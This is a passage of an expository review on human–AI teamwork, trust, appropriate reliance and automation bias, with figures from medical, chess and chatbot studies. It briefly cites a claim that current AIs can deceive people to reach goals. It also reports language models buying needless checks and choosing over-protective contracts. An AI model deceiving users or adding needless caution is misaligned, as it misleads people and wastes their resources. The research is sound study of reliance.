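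The average combines gains and losses. The pair beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People who classified pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, clearly better than either alone. People who looked for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they picked the right side in about 60% of disagreements, but they needed to do so in 69% to match the AI.

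Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The difference in results may also arise partly because people make the final decision. If they are better than the AI, they can keep their own answer whenever they are in doubt and still do as well as they would alone, but if they are worse, doing this loses some of the AI's advantage.

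The kind of task also mattered. Pairs fell 0.27 short of the better member when they had to choose among fixed options, but beat it by 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The second figure rests on only 34 results, and the true effect could be zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative tasks divide more naturally, because a person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine details to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance, too few to show whether that helps.

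Most of these experiments used older AI that could only classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. They covered 420 papers and again found that pairs did better than people alone, by 0.53. But only 54 of the 451 experiments had also tested the AI alone, and in those the pair scored 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone. For the other 397, we cannot tell whether people improved on the AI or held it back.

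The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that pairs are getting worse. The margins of error overlap, the tasks differ, and the newer figure is only −0.20 when eight unusual experiments are excluded. Pairs did better in both respects when they divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models in it are probably well behind current ones.

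People may also do badly because experiments give them little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten papers included feedback. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, pairs scored 0.31 below the better member alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above, although this estimate is based on only 24 results and the true difference could be zero.

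No experiment in the set assigned feedback at random, so something else may explain the difference. But people plausibly can't learn when to contest the AI's answer if they never find out who was right. Doctors can be in this position, since a misdiagnosed patient may go to another clinic.

### What conversation adds and loses

A doctor who only chooses between their own answer and an AI's will be wrong whenever both answers are wrong. In a conversation, the doctor and the AI can reach an answer that neither had at the start. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* gives evidence of this from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They averaged 55.5% alone and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. In the comparison dataset, where the AI only gave advice, people achieved 21 to 38% of the gain they could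 have had by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

Some people were consistently better at working with the AI, and they weren't always the ones who did best alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* links this ability to how well people inferred what the AI knew. This is consistent with the idea that common ground is important, though people who were better at inferring what the AI knew may also have differed in other ways.

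Information can also get lost in conversation. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI assistance gave no advantage to teams checking whether social science results could be reproduced. In a trial with members of the public, the AI seems to have made people worse at part of the task.

In that trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they were considering. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

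When the models received the full description directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. The models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

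The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person added more later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

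People also had trouble using the models' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The models might have helped more by naming fewer conditions and explaining which symptom would distinguish them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, because the doctors who wrote the descriptions had already included every important symptom, whereas a real patient may not know what is important. The participants also weren't ill. The data are from autumn 2024, so current models may ask better questions. Still, testing the models alone would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

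Lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since trained physicians have had similar trouble. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues gained much more from their AI, but they also did no better than the AI alone.

### How chess players stopped making a difference

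Chess has a longer history of such pairs. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, introduced "advanced chess", in which players consult a chess program but choose the moves themselves. Players of correspondence chess, who can take days over each move, may also use chess programs.

In 2005 Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, played Hydra, then arguably the world's strongest chess computer. He won two games and drew one, using an ordinary PC and chess software anyone could buy. *What is the longest game ever played in Correspondence in ICCF Championship?* also says that Hydra would have beaten that software every time. If so, Nickel and his software showed complementarity, because together they beat an opponent that the software could not have beaten alone.

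Since then, engines have improved so much that the human contribution rarely affects the result. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, the American player Jon Edwards recalls winning a tournament in 1996, when engines were still too weak to matter much, with nine more wins than losses. He later won the 32nd world correspondence championship. *080. Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023) counts only three games with a winner among the 119 properly contested in that championship. One-move blunders decided two of those three. All 126 games in the next championship were draws, according to a post in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess.

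Edwards believes he still added something. *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* quotes him describing a game in which he spent 38 moves forcing an opponent to advance one pawn by one square. He says no computer would find this plan, though the game still ended in a draw.

Players may contribute something even when their games end in draws. The Spectator explains that stronger players make fewer mistakes and so draw more often, and a slightly better move may not be enough to beat a nearly perfect opponent. Edwards's plan may have been better than the engine's. But players can still lose by overriding a good move or entering the wrong one. As in the example of the 97% AI, they have very few of the machine's errors left to catch but just as many chances to add their own.

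### What people can add when the AI is better

A person has unusually little to add to an AI's play in chess, because the rules fix the goal and everything relevant is on the board. In most work, people have to choose the goal, and some of the relevant facts aren't recorded anywhere.

Suppose one treatment offers a pianist a slightly better chance of survival but may leave her fingers numb. An AI may estimate both risks better than any doctor, but she has to decide how much playing the piano matters to her. Margondai and colleagues distinguish this kind of judgement, deciding what counts as success, from the ability to verify an AI's output. People don't have to outperform the AI to decide what counts as success. Experiments with an answer key don't test this kind of judgement, because the researchers have already made it.

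People can also contribute local facts. Suppose the AI is right 97% of the time, and 12 of its 30 errors per 1,000 patients come from out-of-date lists of the patients' medicines. A doctor asks every patient what they are taking and overrides the AI only when the list is wrong in a way that matters. If the doctor corrects ten errors and introduces two, the pair is right 97.8% of the time. The doctor doesn't need to be good at diagnosis to improve on the AI's accuracy, because the override rests on information the AI didn't have. Correcting the list and running the AI again may work even better, since the AI may use the new fact better than the doctor would.

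Checking an AI's answer is more useful when the check doesn't depend on the AI's reasoning. A doctor can test a diagnosis an AI made from a patient's record with a blood test or a physical examination, whereas rereading the same record may only repeat the AI's mistake. But people can't check everything, and AI now does some of the checking too. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues set the question and the rules for including studies, and AI agents applied the rules to 15,495 records. The researchers then checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked another 30. If the checker recognises every mistake it sees, a random sample of 30 is almost certain to reveal a mistake that affects a fifth of the papers, but has only about a 26% chance of revealing one that affects 1% of them.

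## Trust, reliance and what makes reliance appropriate

Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of their AI agents' work and accepted the rest unread. Accepting work unread can be careless or sensible, depending on how often the AI is wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it is to find. Researchers have proposed several definitions of appropriate reliance to distinguish the two, and the same person's reliance is sometimes appropriate under one definition and inappropriate under another.

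### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Earlier researchers had called trust an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable and a state of being at risk. Lee and See put these in a sequence that ends in reliance. A person has beliefs about a machine, then forms an attitude towards it, then forms an intention to use it or not, and finally acts. Time pressure and people's confidence in their own ability can each change the action without changing the attitude.

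Attitudes are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' reports of how much they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A trusting attitude also doesn't always make people careless. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

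Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways reliance goes wrong. In this literature, *misuse* means over-reliance, not criminal use of AI. *Disuse* means failing to use, or under-using, a machine that could help. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

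According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the event is that the alarm should detect. Suppose a hospital alarm goes off in 99% of emergencies and 1% of uneventful hours, and an emergency occurs in one hour out of 1,000. In 100,000 hours, the alarm will go off for 99 of the 100 emergencies and another 999 times for nothing. About ten out of eleven alarms are false, so nurses may start to ignore the device despite its accuracy. Parasuraman and Riley also blame some failures on designers and managers who automate a job without considering how this will affect human performance. They call this *abuse*, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

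### Trusting something that cannot betray

Philosophers often use "trust" more narrowly. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier observes that she can't always guard her stamp collection, so she has to leave it with other people. She may rely on someone without trusting them, for example if she expects them to leave the stamps alone only because they fear the police. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains, Baier holds that trust also involves expecting the other person to take care of things out of goodwill. Most philosophers therefore deny that people trust chairs or the weather, even though a collapsing chair can hurt someone.

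The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Baier's test for distinguishing trust from mere reliance, that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes later philosophers for mostly ignoring the words "or at least let down". For example, a friend who sells Baier's stamps betrays her, whereas one who forgets to water her rubber tree arguably just lets her down.

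People can over-trust an AI even if it has no goodwill and therefore can't betray them. Lee and See's definition of trust requires only an expectation that the AI will serve one's goal, and this expectation can be too high. For example, a doctor over-trusts an AI if she expects it to be right 99% of the time when it is right 85% of the time.

A person can also over-trust an AI by expecting goodwill from it. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes performance-based trust, which concerns reliability and competence, from relation-based trust, which concerns sincerity and ethics. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which insurance to buy, and the company that runs it earns a commission on one policy. The user may judge the chatbot's competence correctly but wrongly assume that its recommendation is in their interest. Lee and See point out that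 automation has no intentions but embodies those of its designers, so the user could reasonably feel betrayed by the company. Matthews and colleagues add that current AIs can deceive people to reach a goal, which makes the comparison with a chair less convincing than it was in 2004.

People seem to treat machines and humans differently when deciding whether to delegate. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump. Some handed it to an automatic controller, and others to the same controller believing it was another operator. Participants who thought they came across as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, but this made no difference to whether they delegated to the automatic controller.

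Under the narrower definition of trust, anyone who monitors another person closely is relying on them without trusting them. One drawback of monitoring a colleague is that they may resent it. A doctor can check an AI's every answer without offending it, so the drawbacks are mostly the time and effort that checking takes.

### Three standards

The most common standard judges each case by its outcome. People meet it if they agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong, as *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) explains. This is easy to measure, but people may have no way to tell whether the AI is right. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) cites an older discussion of a machine that is right 99% of the time and a person who is right 50% of the time. If the person can't tell when the machine is wrong, they should always follow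 it, but the outcome standard would still count about one in a hundred of those decisions as over-reliance.

Another standard is calibration, which means that a person's trust should match the AI's actual reliability. Lee and See add that trust should have good *resolution*, so that large differences in the AI's capability produce large differences in trust. They also want trust to be *specific* to the function and the moment. Suppose the AI in the running example is right for 90% of adults and 60% of children, and five patients in six are adults, so it is right 85% of the time overall. A doctor who expects 85% accuracy for everyone is perfectly calibrated on average, but trusts the AI slightly too little with adults and far too much with children.

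Calibrated trust doesn't mean following the AI as often as it is right. If the doctor followed it in a random 85% of their disagreements, the pair would be right about 83% of the time, less often than if the doctor always followed it.

The third standard is expected value, under which reliance is appropriate if the person used the AI in the best way given what they could have known and what was at stake. Whether reliance was appropriate therefore doesn't depend on how things turned out, just as ignoring a red light is a bad decision even if the driver gets home safely. This standard is the most defensible of the three but also the hardest to apply, because someone has to estimate the probabilities and put a value on the results.

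### When a check is worth its cost

A person who gets an answer from an AI can accept it or check it first. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, *c* the cost of checking, and *q* the chance that a check would catch a wrong answer.

Accepting the answer unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Checking costs c, and errors still get through with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so the expected total is c + (1 − p)(1 − q)L. Checking is better when this total is smaller than (1 − p)L, which simplifies to

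q(1 − p)L > c.

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot when a café opens. The chatbot is right about opening hours 95% of the time, and a wrong answer leads to a wasted 20-minute walk. Checking the café's website takes three minutes and catches 90% of errors. A check therefore saves 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 minutes on average but takes three, so the traveller is right not to check. Over 100 such questions, the traveller would lose about 100 minutes by never checking and about 310 minutes by always checking.

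On about five of those 100 occasions, the traveller accepts a wrong answer. Each of these counts as over-reliance, even though the policy that led to it was rational. The traveller should check the answer when asking about the last train home, even though the AI is just as reliable and the traveller may trust it just as much. If missing that train means a ten-hour wait, the same three-minute check saves an average of 27 minutes.

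Checking can be useless even when the stakes are high, because the check may have almost no chance of catching an error. A patient who asks a chatbot whether it is sure about a dose may learn very little, but calling a pharmacist is likely to expose a mistake.

The rule rests on the assumption that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a doctor's review corrects half of an AI's errors but also spoils 2% of its right answers. If the AI is right 85% of the time, reviewing 1,000 cases corrects 75 errors and introduces 17. If it is right 97% of the time, the same review corrects 15 errors and introduces about 19, so it does more harm than good even if it takes no time or money.

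The rule also assumes that the user knows p. A new user has to learn it, and checking answers is one of the main ways. Early checks can be worth making even if the rule wouldn't justify any of them on its own, because they help the user judge whether later answers need checking. A hospital also can't simply leave the calculation to its doctors, since the doctor spends time on the check while the patient bears most of the loss from a missed error.

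### Two ratios and 200 patients

Schemmer and colleagues wanted to measure whether people rely on the right answers. In their method, a person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Researchers can use the initial answer to distinguish someone the AI misled from someone who would have been wrong anyway.

They calculate two ratios from the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree:

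- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those in which the person was wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person holds out against the AI, out of those in which the person was right and the AI wrong.

Of 200 patients in the running example, Dr Adams and Dr Brown are each initially right about 140 of them, and the AI is right about 170. Their errors are independent. Both doctors keep any answer that the AI agrees with.

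| Initial answers | Patients | Adams finally right | Brown finally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 119 | 119 | 119 |
| Only the AI right | 51 | 45 | 30 |
| Only the doctor right | 21 | 6 | 21 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 170 | 170 |

Both doctors are right 85% of the time, but Adams relies on the AI too much and Brown too little. Adams switches to right advice in 45 of 51 cases (88%) but resists wrong advice in only 6 of 21 (29%), so she gives up 15 correct diagnoses. Brown never gives up a correct diagnosis, but he switches to right advice in only 30 of 51 cases (59%) and so misses 21 chances to correct his own mistakes. A third doctor who copied the AI every time would also be right about 170 patients. A hospital that looked only at accuracy couldn't tell Adams's problem from Brown's, and might send both on the same training course.

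How often people accept correct advice can also be misleading if we don't know their initial answers. Adams accepts correct advice in 164 of 170 cases (96%), but in 119 of those she had already reached the same answer.

Both doctors have the same accuracy as the AI because half of their overrides are right and half are wrong. Adams makes six of each, and Brown makes 21 of each.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was right 86% of the time in general, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. Participants who saw only its verdict switched to right advice in 29.6% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 71.9%. They therefore switched to wrong advice in 28.1% of cases, almost as often as to right advice, so they seem mostly to have stuck with their own answers. The researchers, however,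 took the high rate of rejecting wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it.

When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, people switched to right advice more often, in 38.9% of cases, while the rate at which they resisted wrong advice hardly changed. This suggests they got slightly better at telling good advice from bad, although the evidence was borderline. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised the rate of switching to right advice compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered the rate of resisting wrong advice compared with no explanation. An increase in one rate is therefore hard to interpret without the other. In the hotel experiment, people who trusted the AI more were slightly better at accepting right advice and slightly worse at resisting wrong advice.

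The method has a drawback, because answering first may make people think harder or cling to their initial answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why their participants switched so rarely. Researchers also disagree on how to label outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three classifications, in which switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is variously called "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance".

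### Following too often or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. This resolves an apparent contradiction. If a pair does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. Yet researchers often find that such pairs lose points because the person accepted wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

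They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. Adams follows the AI in 60 of 72 disagreements, or 83%. They define the appropriate reliance level as that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information as Adams, uses it perfectly, and picks whichever of the two answers has the higher expected value.

Suppose the only useful clue is that 12 of the 72 disagreements involve patients whose medicine lists are out of date. Adams's initial answer is right for nine of these 12, while the AI is right for 48 of the other 60. The rational decision-maker overrides the AI for the 12 and follows it for the 60, getting 119 + 9 + 48 = 176 patients right. Adams also follows the AI 60 times, so on this definition she doesn't over-rely on it. But she gets only 170 patients right, because too many of the 12 cases she overrode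 were the wrong ones to override.

Guo and colleagues express such losses as a share of what the pair could have gained over the better of its two members. If R is the rational decision-maker's score, R₀ the better member's score, B the person's actual score, and Rₘ the best score anyone could get at the person's reliance level, then:

- reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)
- discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

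For Adams, R and Rₘ are both 176 and R₀ and B are both 170, so the reliance loss is zero and the discrimination loss is 100%. If the available information could have settled every disagreement, however, the rational decision-maker would be right about 191 patients and would follow the AI in only 51 of the 72 disagreements (71%). Adams would then be over-relying. The best possible score at her reliance level would be 182, so 9/21 of her loss (43%) would come from following the AI too often and 57% from following it in the wrong cases. Brown follows the AI 30 times and is right to do so every time, so all of Brown's loss would come from following it too rarely.

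Adams made the same decisions in both versions. Whether she over-relied depends on what she could have known, and a record of right and wrong answers doesn't include that.

Guo and colleagues re-examined three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling them how accurate the AI was overall would probably not have helped much, but showing them what kinds of question it got wrong might have. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction relied on it closer to the right amount, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. In a study of hotel reviews, the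 AI was so much more accurate than people that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from considering their answers.

The rational score is hard to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper estimate, which in effect gives the decision-maker hindsight, and checked their conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. Their definition also covers only a choice between two answers, so it doesn't apply when a doctor and a chatbot arrive at a third diagnosis through discussion.

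### When there is no agreed right answer

All these measures require knowing which answers are correct. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to give up a secure job to care for her father. Nobody can assign her case to a row of the 200-patient table, and p, the chance that the advice is right, has no clear meaning. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance is harder to detect in such decisions but may matter more, since uncritical agreement can affect a person's well-being, identity and autonomy. Even factual answers from a language model can be partly right, and the two ratios can't account for a page of sound advice that contains one dangerous sentence.

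The woman can still check parts of her decision. The chatbot may have the wrong figure for the cost of a carer or the leave her employer allows. She can also describe the situation again in different words, and if the advice reverses, it was poor evidence of what she should do. This is worth trying because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, earlier research found that AI advice can sway people's moral judgements even when it is inconsistent.

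The same paper notes that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. If the woman already wants to stay in her job, she may accept advice to stay without noticing that it rests on a view of family duty that she rejects. One could call this over-reliance if she would have decided differently after considering the reasons. That standard doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but it takes her values as given. If months of conversation with the chatbot have changed what she values, she may endorse the reasons because of the chatbot's influence, and the standard wouldn't count this as over-reliance.

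### Whether language models rely well on others

Language models now also have to decide when to rely on people and on other models. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models in 324 scenarios with imperfect partners. In each scenario, a model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a task, check a partner's work or pay for a backup. The rules and costs were explicit, so Chu and Huang could calculate which action had the highest expected value at every step, including the value of what the model would learn for later decisions.

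OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three steps in 314 scenarios, or 96.9%. The weakest model did so in 56.5%. Many of the errors were unnecessary tests. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash bought a test in 26 of 32 scenarios where the best first move was to test neither of two partners, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29. The seven models bought 108 such tests in total, 61 of which could not have improved any later decision.

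In one scenario, an archive team could test a junior source before relying on it. The test cost 0.30 units and would reduce expected later losses by only 0.046, so under the checking rule it was clearly not worth buying. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. After the source succeeded in Gemini's test, Gemini made the best choices from then on, so someone who looked only at those later decisions would have missed the waste.

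In a scenario about contracts, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted to a partner's record in the right direction but chose too much protection whether the partner had succeeded or failed. The best policy was to keep a basic contract after a success and switch to one with performance incentives after a failure. The models chose the incentive contract after a success and an even more protective, guaranteed contract after a failure. Some models also skipped checks that were worth making, so excessive caution wasn't the only problem.

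In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence. This corrected some errors but introduced others, which suggests that the models had trouble both estimating probabilities and using them. Real work is harder in one respect, because nobody specifies the rules or how bad each outcome would be. An agent deciding whether to interrupt a programmer would have to estimate how likely the programmer is to know the answer, how much damage a wrong guess would do, and how disruptive the interruption would be.

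## Over-reliance within a single task

People who accept an AI's answer have rarely worked out whether checking it would be worth the effort, and often they haven't thought of checking. Long before language models existed, researchers began studying why people accept wrong output from machines. They mostly call it *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid over other evidence or to miss problems it fails to flag.

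### Why people accept wrong output

Automation bias can lead people to act on bad advice, as when a doctor treats a patient because the AI displays a yes, even though a blood test suggests otherwise. It can also lead them to miss things, so a radiologist who studies the two spots a program has marked on a scan may overlook a third. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which wrong prompts from detection software made people miss cancers they had found unaided.

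The clearest estimate of the bias in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy also fell, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

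These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they don't show how much worse wrong advice is than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

People over-rely on AI partly because they have limited attention and direct it where it seems most needed. Parasuraman and Manzey gave this explanation of automation bias in a 2010 review, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises. Suppose a doctor reads an AI-written summary every ten minutes, and 97% of the summaries are right. A wrong one arrives about once every five and a half hours. With phone calls to answer and patients waiting, the doctor reads the summaries less closely, and on most days this does no harm. Competing tasks can't be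 the whole explanation, though, since *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* notes that the bias also appears when people have only one task.

Fluent text may make over-reliance worse. People often hesitate when they don't know an answer, so a smooth reply from a person is some evidence that it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models state invented facts in the same confident style as true ones, and that readers take statements without a hedge such as "perhaps" as confident. Users may then mistake fluency for accuracy. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no studies that directly tested whether generative models make automation bias more likely.

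People also defer more when an answer is harder to check. Some of this deference is sensible, but a 30-page contract, which is harder to check than a one-line answer, also has many more places for a mistake.

### Tri-System Theory

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that older ideas such as automation bias don't fully capture what people do with chatbots. Their Tri-System Theory adds an artificial System 3 to the intuitive System 1 and the analytical System 2. System 3 operates outside the brain, runs automatically, draws on data and responds to the person in real time. It can support the person's own thinking or take its place. Shaw and Nave describe six routes from a problem to a response, illustrated here with a manager who receives a quotation from a supplier:

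| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 responds and detects no conflict | The price looks fair, so the manager accepts |
| Deliberation | System 1 detects a conflict and System 2 takes over | The manager notices that delivery costs extra and works out the total |
| Cognitive offloading | System 3 assists while the person keeps reasoning | The manager has an AI add up the costs, then compares the total with last year's |
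| Cognitive surrender | After a brief glance, the person adopts System 3's answer without checking it | The manager pastes the quotation into a chatbot, which recommends accepting, and accepts |
| Autopilot | System 3 responds without the person | Software accepts the quotation before the manager has seen it |
| Recursive or hybrid | The systems correct or retrain one another | The chatbot recommends accepting, and the manager checks the delivery charge before agreeing |

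In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says surrender differs from offloading because the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it without realising it. Shaw and Nave add that surrender isn't always irrational.

The routes differ in the person's thinking. Two managers may both accept the quotation after the same recommendation, one through surrender and the other through careful checking, and nobody could tell which was which from their decisions alone.

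### Three experiments with a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave tested the theory with seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20.

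In Study 1, 121 people answered the questions alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Without telling participants, Shaw and Nave instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened it for slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The accuracy figures for people with access include those who never opened the chatbot, although Wharton Executive Education describes the rise of 25 percentage points as the effect of consulting the AI.

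People who reported more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. People who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong advice.

In Study 2, 485 people could use the chatbot on every question except one, which was placed at random, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered accuracy on the unaided question from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell less where the chatbot was right, from 80.0% to 71.3%. Where it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate AI can buffer the effects of time pressure, but these results come from people who chose to use the chatbot. In the pooled data from all three studies, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on unaided questions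 and on questions where the chatbot was right. Across all participants, an accurate chatbot raised scores but did not reduce the effect of the time limit.

Study 3 tested, with 450 people, whether paying for accuracy would make them more careful. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Because the same group got both the rewards and the feedback, the study can't separate their effects.

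Even with both, people still followed wrong advice more than half the time. Across all three studies, which covered 1,372 people and 9,593 answers, the odds of a correct answer were 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

### How many mistakes the chatbot caused

A chatbot that is wrong half the time sounds worse than useless, but it helped people in most of these conditions. In Study 1, the two accuracy figures for people with the chatbot average about 51% if we weight them equally, which is more than people achieved alone. It is also slightly above the 50% that the chatbot itself would have scored. The other studies are similar:

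| Condition | Unaided | With the chatbot, on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 51.3% | +5.5 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | +5.0 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% | +6.3 |
| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | +7.2 |
| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | −0.9 |

The unaided figures for Studies 2 and 3 come from one question per person, so the differences are rough estimates. In the last row, rewards and feedback made people much better than the chatbot, and having it no longer helped them.

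If people used a chatbot the same way whatever its accuracy, then based on the Study 1 figures, access would help as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, people would score about 69%. Most of the shortfall would come from questions for which they never opened it, so the same behaviour would be mainly under-reliance. In practice, people would probably learn to use a good chatbot more often.

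The figure of 79.8% also exaggerates the harm, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answers anyway. For every 100 questions on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, people opened it for about 53 and gave its wrong answer to about 42. But access to it reduced the number of right answers by only about 14. If access made no difference when people didn't open the chatbot, it caused about a third of those 42 mistakes.

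A trial with pathologists suggests that the share can be even smaller. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 93 diagnoses that matched an incorrect AI prediction. The pathologist had been right without the AI in only 12 of these cases. Slides that mislead the AI may well be difficult for pathologists too.

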